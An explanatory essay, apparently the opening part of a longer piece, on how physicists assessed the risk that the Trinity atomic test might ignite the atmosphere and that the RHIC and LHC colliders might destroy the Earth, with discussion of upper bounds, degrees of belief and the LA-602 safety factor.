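# Physicists' safety assessments of possibly world-ending experiments, from the Trinity test to the Large Hadron Collider, and what they imply for AI risk estimates

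## Three decisions to proceed, and the ideas needed to judge them

Physicists have several times asked whether an experiment they were preparing could destroy the Earth. The main cases are the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, and the start-up of two particle colliders: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States, which began operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) on the French-Swiss border, which first carried a beam in 2008. In each case a few physicists studied the danger and concluded that there was little or none, and the experiment went ahead. A study like these, whose conclusion is used to justify proceeding, is a go-ahead assessment. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent says the RHIC studies were used this way.

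All these cases raise the question of how anyone can know that an experiment is safe when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Aircraft designers can break a wing on a test rig, and investigators can examine a wreck, but *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a survey of such episodes by the research group AI Impacts, points out that no trial could have exposed the bomb's danger, because nobody would have survived to observe a bad result. The only available evidence is indirect, mainly calculations from known physics and natural events similar enough to the experiment to count as earlier trials of it.

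### The atomic bomb

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium and plutonium. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to judge whether such a bomb could work. Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, put the meeting in July and list Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present; Seidel, in *The Berkeley summer study*, puts it in June. The theorists soon agreed that a fission bomb was feasible and turned to a larger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, join together. Teller then asked whether a fission bomb that could set off such reactions in deuterium might also set them off in the nitrogen of the atmosphere, with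 each reaction heating more air until the whole atmosphere had burned.

In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the wartime laboratory in Chicago. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but Bethe's account and Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) both point to 1942. The earlier date fits better because the trip followed directly on Teller's question. Konopinski later made fuller calculations at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in a secret report.

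The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The device stood on a 100-foot tower and worked by implosion, in which conventional explosives crushed a plutonium core until a runaway fission chain reaction began. The explosion did not ignite the air. According to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*, it released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted.

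### The colliders

An accelerator uses electric and magnetic fields to drive charged particles to nearly the speed of light. In the older kind of experiment, the beam strikes a stationary block of material, whereas in a collider two beams meet head-on.

The first accelerator to prompt a fear of this kind was the Bevalac, at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which from 1974 fired nuclei at fixed targets rather than at each other. Some physicists wondered whether it might make an abnormally dense form of nuclear matter that would grow by absorbing everything around it. Kapusta (2008) recounts in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that a committee met for a day and a half in January 1978, after experiments with light nuclei had begun but before an upgrade for heavy ones, and agreed unanimously that no such matter would form. One member, Tsung-Dao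 Lee, had helped to propose this form of matter. The committee's reasoning filled a single page, dated May 1979. When Kapusta asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could find no record of it.

RHIC received much more attention. It is a ring 3.9 kilometres around at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, in which gold nuclei collide. Its builders wanted to make quark-gluon plasma, the state of matter that filled the universe in its first microsecond. In this plasma, quarks (the constituents of protons and neutrons) and the gluons that bind them move freely. *Scientific American* described the project in March 1999, and worried readers wrote in. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether it was certain that the collider lacked the energy to make a miniature black hole, an object so dense that nothing escapes it, which might then swallow the planet. The magazine printed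 his letter in July with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who called the black hole scenario incredible but volunteered a "speculative but quite respectable" possibility that the collisions might produce strangelets. He added that a doomsday was not plausible in this case either.

A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter that contains strange quarks, heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, they would attract ordinary nuclei and might convert them, one after another, into more strange matter. On 18 July 1999 the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had already appointed a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek. Their report was dated 28 September, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal scholar's history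 of the collider disputes.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which they later revised for a journal. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. They saw no reason to delay the machine. Brookhaven National Laboratory celebrated RHIC's commissioning on 4 October and told the press about the review two days later, in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999). Meanwhile, three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had also concluded in their own paper that RHIC was safe.

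CERN had an interest in the matter because it was building the LHC, which occupies a tunnel 26.7 kilometres around and about 100 metres underground. The LHC mostly collides protons to search for new particles, above all the Higgs boson, but it can also collide lead nuclei, much as RHIC collides gold nuclei. The lead collisions revived the strangelet question, and the proton collisions led critics back to black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space make gravity strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to create tiny black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but the critics asked what would happen if it did not.

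CERN commissioned two safety reviews. A group of six, only one of them from CERN, published the first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Five physicists, four of them from CERN's own theory division, updated it shortly before the collider started. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) repeated the earlier finding that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". A critical legal study, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), stresses that the grounds for this finding had changed, as physicists replaced old safety arguments that theory had undermined. Protons first circulated in the collider on 10 September 2008. An electrical fault stopped the machine nine days later, and collisions began in November 2009.

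### Fusion, cross sections and temperature

Teller worried about fusion, in which two light nuclei join or rearrange themselves and release energy. All nuclei are positively charged, so they repel one another and react only if they approach at high speed. Heat supplies that speed, since the temperature of a gas measures how energetically its particles move.

Even fast nuclei usually miss each other, so physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the area of an imaginary target that the incoming particle would have to hit. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is about the cross-sectional area of a large nucleus. A cross section changes with the energy of the particles, often steeply, and theory does not always predict it reliably. Chadwick and colleagues report that wartime physicists measured the cross section for fusing deuterium with tritium, a still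 heavier form of hydrogen, and found it was about a hundred times that for fusing deuterium with itself. Bethe at first refused to believe the early results. Nobody had measured the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, the one that mattered for the air, before Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke write that this is why the physicists could not rule out ignition altogether.

Physicists in this field usually measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The larger units keV, MeV, GeV and TeV are each a thousand times the one before. Physicists also give temperatures in electronvolts, because each temperature corresponds to a typical energy per particle. One electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 degrees, so a deuterium-tritium gas at 10 keV, a typical temperature for fusion, is at more than 100 million degrees. The 1946 report on the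 atmosphere gives its temperatures in MeV, each of which is nearly 12 billion degrees.

### Collision energy and cosmic rays

The energy of a collision in a collider is tiny by everyday standards. Two protons meeting in the LHC at its design energy of 7 TeV each release about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, a comparison Ellis and colleagues use. The collision is unusual because that energy is packed into a very small space. Jaffe and colleagues stress the difference between total energy and energy density. If total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. A gold nucleus contains 197 protons and neutrons (nucleons), and at RHIC each nucleon carries up to 100 GeV, so a pair of gold nuclei brings about 39 TeV to the collision. That is nearly three times the 14 TeV of two LHC protons, but it is spread over hundreds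 of nucleons.

The energy available to make new particles also depends on whether the target is moving. When a fast particle hits one at rest, the debris must carry the original momentum forward, and most of the energy goes into that motion. When two equal beams meet head-on, their momenta cancel, and all of the energy is available to make new particles. To match a head-on collision between two protons of energy B, a proton striking a stationary one needs an energy of about 2B²/m, where m is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, 0.94 GeV. RHIC's 100 GeV per nucleon therefore corresponds to roughly 20 TeV per nucleon on a fixed target. The LHC's 7 TeV corresponds to about 10¹⁷ eV, some fifteen thousand times the energy of each proton in the beam.

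No accelerator on Earth can drive a particle to 10¹⁷ eV, but some cosmic rays exceed that energy, and the most energetic on record reach about 10²⁰ eV. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly single protons, that cross space at nearly the speed of light and strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. The cosmic-ray argument is that a collision is safe because nature has produced similar collisions many times without disaster. The collisions are not identical, however, because new particles made by two opposed beams may come out almost at rest relative to the Earth, whereas those made by a cosmic ray fly onward at great speed. A slow particle has more opportunity to do harm where it was made.

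### Bounds and estimates

Safety assessments that support going ahead often contain a very small number, and readers easily mistake what kind of number it is. An estimate says how probable something is. An upper bound is a value that, according to some argument, the probability does not exceed. If someone draws a ball from an urn a thousand times, putting it back each time, and never sees a red one, they can be fairly confident that at most 0.3 per cent of the balls are red. If the share were higher, the chance of drawing no red balls would have been less than 5 per cent. But 0.3 per cent is only an upper bound, and there may be no red balls at all. Another thousand draws without a red ball would halve the bound, even though the urn's contents would not have changed.

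The RHIC figures are bounds in this sense. Jaffe and colleagues write p for the probability of a single dangerous event during the machine's life, which they take to be ten years and about 200 billion gold collisions. AI Impacts reports that their upper bounds on p for strangelets range from 10⁻⁵ down to 2×10⁻¹¹ depending on the assumptions, a factor of 500,000. The bounds differ because the arguments for them differ in strength, and they would differ even if strangelets did not exist. A bound is also not enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking, and the four physicists expressly declined to say what value of p would be acceptable.

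### Chance and degree of belief

The word "probability" also has two meanings here. It can describe a fact about the world, such as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour, which does not depend on what anyone knows. It can also measure how strongly a person believes something, given what he or she knows. A patient either has a certain disease or does not, so a doctor who puts the probability at one in ten is describing his or her own uncertainty.

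Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and a bomb of a given design either can or cannot. The answer depends on the cross section of nitrogen and on how fast hot air loses heat, which were the same in 1945 as they are now, whatever the builders believed. Bethe made this point in 1976, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right that ignition was not a matter of physical chance. But people still had to decide whether to fire the bomb based on what they knew, and some were surer than others. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain at Trinity and worried only that the device would fizzle. James Conant, a chemist and senior administrator of wartime science, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. The historian Alex Wellerstein,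 who quotes Conant's recollection on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, also reproduces a letter of October 1945 in which Teller said that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts" than those he could draw on by then. Wellerstein suspects Teller of exaggerating the old doubt to make the hydrogen bomb look safe by comparison. Even so, the letter is about how much the physicists knew, which could improve without any change in whether the bomb could ignite the air.

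The two meanings give different risks for a series of tests. If each test had a one in a thousand physical chance of igniting the air, the chance of disaster over a thousand tests would be about 63 per cent. If instead the physicists think there is a one in a thousand chance that a bomb of this design can ignite the air at all, the risk of the whole series is still one in a thousand, and nearly all of it falls on the first test.

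Collider risks involve both degrees of belief and chance. Whether dangerous strangelets can exist is a matter of natural law, about which physicists can only have degrees of belief. If they can exist, whether a particular collision would make one is a matter of chance. Kapusta applies this distinction to a much-quoted figure for RHIC, a yearly probability of less than 1 in 5 million. He points out that a lottery with such odds eventually has a winner, while RHIC might run forever with no possibility of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physicist assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to nature allowing dangerous strangelets, and thinks that, if it does, ten years of running would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing one. The risk over those ten years is then 1 in 100,000. Another ten years would roughly double it, but no length of running could raise it above 1 in 1,000.

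## Calculation from theory: could a bomb ignite the air?

The fullest surviving answer to Teller's question is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. They finished it thirteen months after Trinity, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists knew when they fired the first bomb. But they wrote out their assumptions one by one, and later physicists could check them.

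The authors asked whether air heated by a bomb could gain energy from nuclear reactions faster than it lost it. They did not calculate a probability. Much of the data they needed did not exist in 1946. Where a value was in doubt, they chose the one that made ignition look easier, a policy they stated at the outset. Such a choice, which ensures that any error overstates the danger, is called a conservative assumption.

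### Energy gained against energy lost

A fire spreads when each burning layer heats the next one enough to make it burn too, and a nuclear fire in the air would have to spread in the same way. Fusion throws out fast nuclei, which heat the surrounding air by striking other nuclei and can cause more fusion. But air at such temperatures also contains loose electrons, which turn part of the energy into X-rays that carry it away. A newly heated region can pass the fire on only if fusion supplies energy faster than the region loses it. Otherwise the region cools and the reaction dies out. The physicists calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures and found no ignition temperature, at which the gain would overtake the loss.

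This comparison treats the X-rays as lost. They do escape from thin, very hot air, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its radiation in. According to the original calculation, trapped radiation would not keep the fire going, because the radiation itself would absorb too much energy. The energy needed to fill a space with radiation rises as the fourth power of the temperature. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused and no radiation could get out, the radiation would take up nearly all the energy released, and the temperature would settle at about 16 million degrees, or 1.4 keV, far too cool for nitrogen to go on fusing. A fire could spread only if the nuclei stayed much hotter than the radiation around them, and then the escaping X-rays would drain its energy.

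### Why nitrogen was the danger

Air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and 21 per cent oxygen, with a little argon and carbon. The nuclei of oxygen, carbon and argon are more stable than those of nitrogen and can release comparatively little energy. A nitrogen-14 nucleus, with seven protons and seven neutrons, breaks up more easily. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, their protons and neutrons can regroup into more tightly bound nuclei, releasing the difference in binding energy.

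The two nuclei may merge completely into silicon-28, which releases about 27 MeV, the most a single collision between them can yield. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" leaves out this outcome because such captures are rare and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which do not heat the air nearby. Usually the merged nucleus throws out a particle. The most energetic result of that kind is a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The report assigns every reaction the energy of this outcome, which it puts at 17.7 MeV (modern masses give 17.2). Some collisions would yield less. If the nuclei regroup into carbon and oxygen, for instance, the yield is only about 10.5 MeV.

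They had no measurement of the cross section, so they based it on the size of the nuclei. Two nitrogen nuclei begin to touch when their centres are about 8 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres apart, and a circle of that radius has an area of 2 barns. They took this area as the cross section, and so assumed that every collision in which the nuclei touch causes a reaction.

Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, and two of them need a combined energy of roughly 9 MeV to overcome that repulsion and touch. Below that energy they can react only by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally gets through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. George Gamow published a formula for the probability of this in 1928, and he and Teller later used it to calculate how fast nuclei react inside stars. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* makes the calculation for the air twice, once with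 Gamow's factor applied below the barrier and once, more pessimistically, with the full 2 barns at every energy.

The rate of gain follows from these figures. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of T MeV, two of them approach each other at an average speed of about 5.9 × 10⁸ × √T centimetres per second. Multiplying the density by the cross section and the speed gives the number of reactions that one nucleus undergoes each second. Each reaction uses up two nuclei, so each nucleus gets credit for half of the 17.7 MeV. The result is

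gain per nitrogen nucleus = 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond,

or about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at a temperature of 10 MeV.

Other reactions might have added to this. The authors worried particularly about hydrogen, because a bomb over the sea could raise clouds of steam. They expected the cross section for a proton striking nitrogen to be at most about 1 barn, and concluded that such reactions could not add significantly to a total they had already exaggerated. They applied the same reasoning to the neutrons, protons and alpha particles that nitrogen fusion would release. Physicists had measured the reactions of moderate-energy neutrons and alpha particles with nitrogen, and the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn even at its peaks.

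### How hot air cools

An electron that passes close to a nucleus emits an X-ray as it swerves. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"), was the main energy loss in the calculation. Its strength depends on the temperature of the electrons, which can be cooler than the nuclei.

Fusion energy goes mostly to the nuclei first, because particles of similar mass exchange energy efficiently when they collide. A nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times heavier than an electron, so it transfers energy to electrons slowly. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that all of the energy goes first to the nuclei, then calculates the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it. With the nuclei at 10 MeV, the electrons stay a little below 0.5 MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less, which makes the reaction harder to quench.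 Assuming the same temperature for nuclei and electrons would have given a larger energy loss and a more reassuring result.

The estimate of energy loss had more experimental support than the estimate of energy gain. Wiescher (2024), in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame, where physicists used an 8-million-volt accelerator to study how electrons and X-rays interact with matter. He says the results confirmed the energy losses that Arthur Compton had estimated and that later appeared in LA-602. No comparable experiment supported the figure of 2 barns used to estimate the gain.

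"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" defines the safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. Above 1, the air loses more energy than it gains and the reaction dies out. The safety factor runs into the thousands at the lower temperatures on the paper's graph, but it drops quickly as the air gets hotter and is only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The paper's summary calls this drop "disquieting".

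The drop comes mostly from the electrical barrier. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the air in the Trinity fireball reached only a few million degrees. At 3 million degrees, Gamow's factor slows nitrogen fusion by more than 300 powers of ten, so heat alone would probably not fuse even one pair of nuclei in the whole atmosphere. At 10 MeV (116 billion degrees), a typical collision carries about 15 MeV and the barrier hardly matters. The result then depends on the guessed cross section and the electrons.

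Wiescher writes that the safety factor also falls as density rises, which would matter for underwater explosions. In the 1946 formulas, however, density very nearly cancels out. A nucleus in denser air meets more nuclei to fuse with and more electrons to lose energy to, so the rates of fusion and energy loss rise in the same proportion. Density does affect how much material a bomb must heat before the comparison of these rates applies.

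### The air a bomb would have to heat

If the heated region is too small, the fast particles from each fusion escape before they give up their energy to the air inside it. In cold air, an alpha particle of this energy stops within a few tens of centimetres, mainly because it loses energy to slow electrons. In air heated to 10 MeV, the electrons move faster than the alpha particle and slow it much less, so it travels far. The paper estimates the distance at 57 metres and takes a sphere of that radius as the minimum a bomb would have to heat.

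Such a sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and holds some 930 tonnes of air, or roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. A particle in a gas at temperature T has an average energy of 1.5 × T, so at 10 MeV each nucleus carries 15 MeV and the nuclei together carry 6 × 10³² MeV. The electrons are cooler and carry about 1 MeV each, which adds 3 × 10³² MeV. The total is about 9 × 10³² MeV, the energy released by 34,000 megatons of TNT.

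A kilogram of plutonium contains 2.5 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and each releases about 180 MeV promptly when it splits, so splitting them all yields about 4.5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the sphere would therefore take the fission of 2 million kilograms. Roughly one kilogram fissioned at Trinity. If all of its energy had gone into heating air, it could have brought about half a cubic metre to 10 MeV. That is a ball with a radius of 50 centimetres, and alpha particles would have escaped it at once.

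Even this overstates what the bomb could do. The paper estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could go into producing such a temperature. At that limit, the mass needed rises to 200 million kilograms, and Trinity fell short by a factor of more than 100 million. The low safety factor at 10 MeV therefore hardly mattered for the first bomb, which could not heat anything like enough air to that temperature.

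Teller and his co-authors were less comfortable about the larger bombs he was already planning. A hydrogen bomb, they wrote, might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of equal energy. Deuterium nuclei carry a single charge and deflect electrons only weakly, so burning deuterium turns less of its energy into radiation and leaves more to heat the air. They also considered whether nitrogen might fuse mainly into carbon and oxygen. These nuclei carry three and four times the charge of an alpha particle and stop sooner, so heating a sphere of air only 7 metres in radius might be enough to ignite the atmosphere. That sphere holds 1/540 as much air as the earlier one, and heating it would take about 60 megatons, not far above the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. But each reaction would release 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. The safety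 argument would then depend much less on the size of the bomb and much more on the calculated rates.

### Scattered light and open questions

Large bombs cause a further energy loss, which the authors had left out of the figure of 1.6. An X-ray crossing very hot air sometimes collides with an electron, which is called Compton scattering. The electrons are so energetic that the X-ray usually gains energy and the electrons cool faster, whereas in cold matter the X-ray would lose energy. In air of ordinary density an X-ray travels at least about 40 metres between collisions, so most X-rays escape a small fireball without hitting an electron, but they are likely to scatter before leaving a large one. The electrons therefore lose energy faster as the fireball grows. The authors estimated that this loss would stop the burning within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth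 of the atmosphere.

The summary of LA-602, reprinted in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, states that even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, Compton scattering would "provide a further safety factor" and make a chain reaction in air impossible. The last page is more guarded. The estimate of the quenching assumed that the burning advanced as a simple flat front, and LA-602 concedes a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going. It adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might be a worldwide catastrophe, because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. LA-602 concludes that it is unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory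 experimental basis.

Teller was more cautious in the report than in the October 1945 letter contrasting the hydrogen bomb with Trinity, where he wrote that careful calculation had left "not the remotest possibility" of igniting the air. Both documents give the same likely outcome, but in the ten months between them nobody had measured the cross section on which the whole gain depended.

Most of the assumptions in LA-602 exaggerate the danger. It assumes that every collision in which nuclei touch causes a reaction, that every reaction yields 17.7 MeV, that the products deposit their energy where they arise, and that all of this energy reaches the nuclei before the electrons get any. Its authors also knew of several effects that would reduce the bomb energy available to the air, but left them out because they were unsure of them. The heated air would also expand and cool. But pessimistic assumptions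 about known quantities cannot make up for a process missing from the calculation, and the paper's remark about less simple kinds of burning concerned such a process.

### Measurements at Oak Ridge

LA-602 lacked a measured cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen. That measurement came with the effort to develop a hydrogen bomb, which President Truman announced in January 1950. That August a young physicist, Alex Zucker, arrived at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had used electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes during the war. According to a history published by Y-12, he first built a source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons, then fitted a 63-inch cyclotron, a circular accelerator, into the gap of one of the wartime magnets. He and Harry Reynolds measured the cross section and concluded that it was too small to make ignition a credible threat. The Y-12 history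 says Zucker was asked to solve this problem, but Wiescher and Langanke report his recollection that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were wanted.

In his own paper, Wiescher writes that the measurements showed Teller's estimate to be correct, but with Langanke he writes that fusion proved less likely than the geometric cross section implied. Both statements can be true if the 2 barns is a ceiling, as Wiescher describes it elsewhere in his own paper, because a measurement below 2 barns would then confirm the estimate.

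The published evidence from Oak Ridge is more limited than these accounts suggest. In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953) fired nitrogen at a range of light elements and identified the products by their radioactivity. They reported each product's yield relative to that of the sodium-24 that nitrogen makes from carbon, with a probable error of up to 50 per cent when comparing different target elements. Their nitrogen target, tantalum nitride, contained carbon and oxygen impurities. Their counter detected products with half-lives between about a minute and several days. Magnesium-24, silicon-28, carbon-12 and oxygen-16 are all stable, so this method could not detect the reactions that LA-602 treated as most important.

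The beam also covered only part of the energy range in question. It reached 30 MeV and averaged about 19 MeV. Because the target nuclei were at rest, only half of that energy was available for a reaction, at most 15 MeV and about 9.5 MeV on average. Most of the collisions were therefore close to the electrical barrier, while many in a gas at 10 MeV would be well above it.

Later experiments filled this gap. In *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14*, Kolata and DeYoung (1982) identified eleven product nuclei by their gamma rays at collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV, in steps of about a quarter of an MeV. This range covers most collisions in a gas at 10 MeV. The fusion cross section rose at energies above the barrier, then levelled off at a lower value than they had expected from similar nuclei. It stayed at about 1 barn or less. Using 1 barn instead of 2 in the 1946 calculation raises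 the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to a little over 3.

### Larger bombs, and water

Hydrogen bombs tested the conclusion more crudely. They released up to a thousand times the energy of fission bombs, and Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear of ignition persisted throughout the test programme. The largest, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, exploded over the Arctic island group of Novaya Zemlya in 1961 with a yield of 50 megatons. Wiescher and Langanke write that this made it experimentally clear that ignition was out of reach, which is true for bombs up to that size. But Tsar Bomba released only about one 700th of the energy needed to heat the 57-metre sphere, so it did not come near the conditions in which the safety factor is 1.6. For those conditions, the case against ignition still rests on the calculation with the improved cross section.

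In the summer of 1946, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in Operation Crossroads, one above the lagoon and one beneath its surface. Some people feared that the underwater explosion would start a chain reaction in the ocean, and Vice Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, assured the public that it would not. Water is about 800 times denser than air, so fast particles stop in a correspondingly shorter distance. The mass a bomb must heat to contain them is smaller by the square of that ratio, a factor of more than 600,000. The amount of material to be heated therefore protects the sea much less than it protects the air. The sea is safe because of its composition. Wiescher explains that when a proton joins an oxygen nucleus, the reaction releases very little energy and has an extremely small cross section.

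Seawater contains deuterium, which fuses much more readily than ordinary hydrogen, so a full analysis had to include it. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear of ignition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for new calculations on modern computers. Bethe replied in 1976 with a flat denial. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, published a new analysis in *Physical Review A*.

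Weaver and Wood asked what conditions would allow nuclear burning to travel any distance through a flat layer of fluid on a planet or a star. They considered burning in which matter and radiation have similar temperatures, and burning in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation. LA-602 had dealt with the first in a few lines about heat capacity and spent most of its pages on the second. Weaver and Wood also included fusion chain reactions, in which the products of one fusion directly cause another. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation under any circumstances.

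Weaver and Wood also described an ocean that could ignite. About one hydrogen atom in 6,000 in seawater is deuterium. The share would have to be twenty times as high, or one in 300, and ignition would still require an explosion of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of Tsar Bomba. Weaver and Wood called that energy "fantastic", though the asteroid impact at Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago released several times as much. The ocean's low share of deuterium is more reassuring than the energy required, because it does not depend on how large a weapon anyone builds.

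Weaver and Wood's result is stronger than the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602. LA-602 shows that the reaction fails by a modest margin at the worst temperature, if the inputs are right. Weaver and Wood showed that the ocean's share of deuterium is far below what it would need to burn, and chemists can measure that share directly.

### What a margin of 1.6 means

An engineer's beam with a safety factor of 1.6 can carry 1.6 times its intended load. Whether that is enough depends on how well the engineer knows the load and the strength of the steel. Likewise, whether 1.6 is enough for the air depends on how well the energy gain and loss are known. For the factor to fall from 1.6 to 1 at 10 MeV, the gain would have to be 60 per cent larger than assumed, or the loss nearly 40 per cent smaller.

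A gain that large would be hard to achieve. The cross section would have to be 3.2 barns, and later measurements put it at about 1. Alternatively, each reaction would have to supply 28 MeV, but complete fusion into silicon releases only 27. Even if every collision ended that way and all the gamma rays stayed in the heated air, the primary reaction would still produce less energy than was lost. An error in the loss was perhaps the greater concern in 1946, because the loss depended on a chain of calculations about how nuclei heat electrons and how electrons radiate. The physics of each step was well established, however.

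The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two rates, not a probability. If the inputs are right, the reaction dies out at any factor above 1, whether it is 1.6 or 1,000. A larger factor is better only because it leaves more room for error in the inputs. Converting a safety factor into a probability also requires an estimate of how wrong the inputs might be, and LA-602 contains no such estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose a physicist's best estimate of the true ratio is 1.6, with two chances in three of being right to within a factor of 1.3. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true ratio is below 1 is about 1 in 27. If the physicist has the same confidence that the estimate is right to within a factor of 1.1, the probability falls to about 1 in 2 million, although the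 safety factor is still 1.6. Both probabilities are too high for the real problem, because 1.6 was a deliberately low estimate and because they apply only to a bomb that could heat a large enough volume of air to 10 MeV.

The bell curve also covers only errors in quantities that the physicist has thought to include. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb badly underestimated its yield because they had neglected a reaction in its fuel. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 did not consider how the many neutrons from a nuclear explosion would affect nitrogen in the air. Some of these neutrons turn nitrogen-14 into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction releases little energy and could not have spread a fire, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

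## The wartime record and the "three in a million" figure

LA-602 postdates Trinity, so it cannot show what the physicists had worked out by the morning of the test. The evidence for that is a few papers from 1945 and 1946 and a larger number of recollections, most from ten to fifty years later. The figure of three in a million, which writers on AI now cite as the risk the bomb's builders were prepared to take, comes from one of those recollections.

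### Documents from before the test

Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report on ignition in 1943. Its only known trace is a reference to a document numbered LA-001. The number is suspicious because LA-1 was the *Los Alamos Primer*, a summary of lectures that the theorist Robert Serber gave to new staff in April 1943. In his annotated edition of the lectures, also titled *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) calls the summary the laboratory's first technical document, and none of its 22 section headings mentions the air. Perhaps two documents had almost the same number, or someone miscopied the number of a real report. Bethe's memory supports the lost report's existence a little. He told Horgan that Konopinski and a colleague, whose name is inaudible on the tape, wrote "one or two very good papers" on the question, and LA-602 accounts for only one.

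Secrecy helps to explain why so little survives. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, so there are no referees' comments or published replies to help reconstruct them. Some later writers have mistakenly filled this gap with evidence from after the test. A forum post, *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, dates Teller and Konopinski's report to six months before Trinity, but the sentence it reproduces comes from the summary of LA-602, which they finished about nineteen months later than the date the post gives. A reader of the post would conclude that the physicists had the finished argument when they fired the bomb. They may have had most of it, but LA-602 doesn't prove that they did.

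Historians also disagree about when the public could first read LA-602. Nautilus says it was declassified in 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke say 1979. The date matters somewhat because physicists argued about ignition in print in 1975 and 1976. Both sides could have consulted the calculation if it was declassified in 1973, but if it stayed classified until 1979, the critics had to trust it without reading it.

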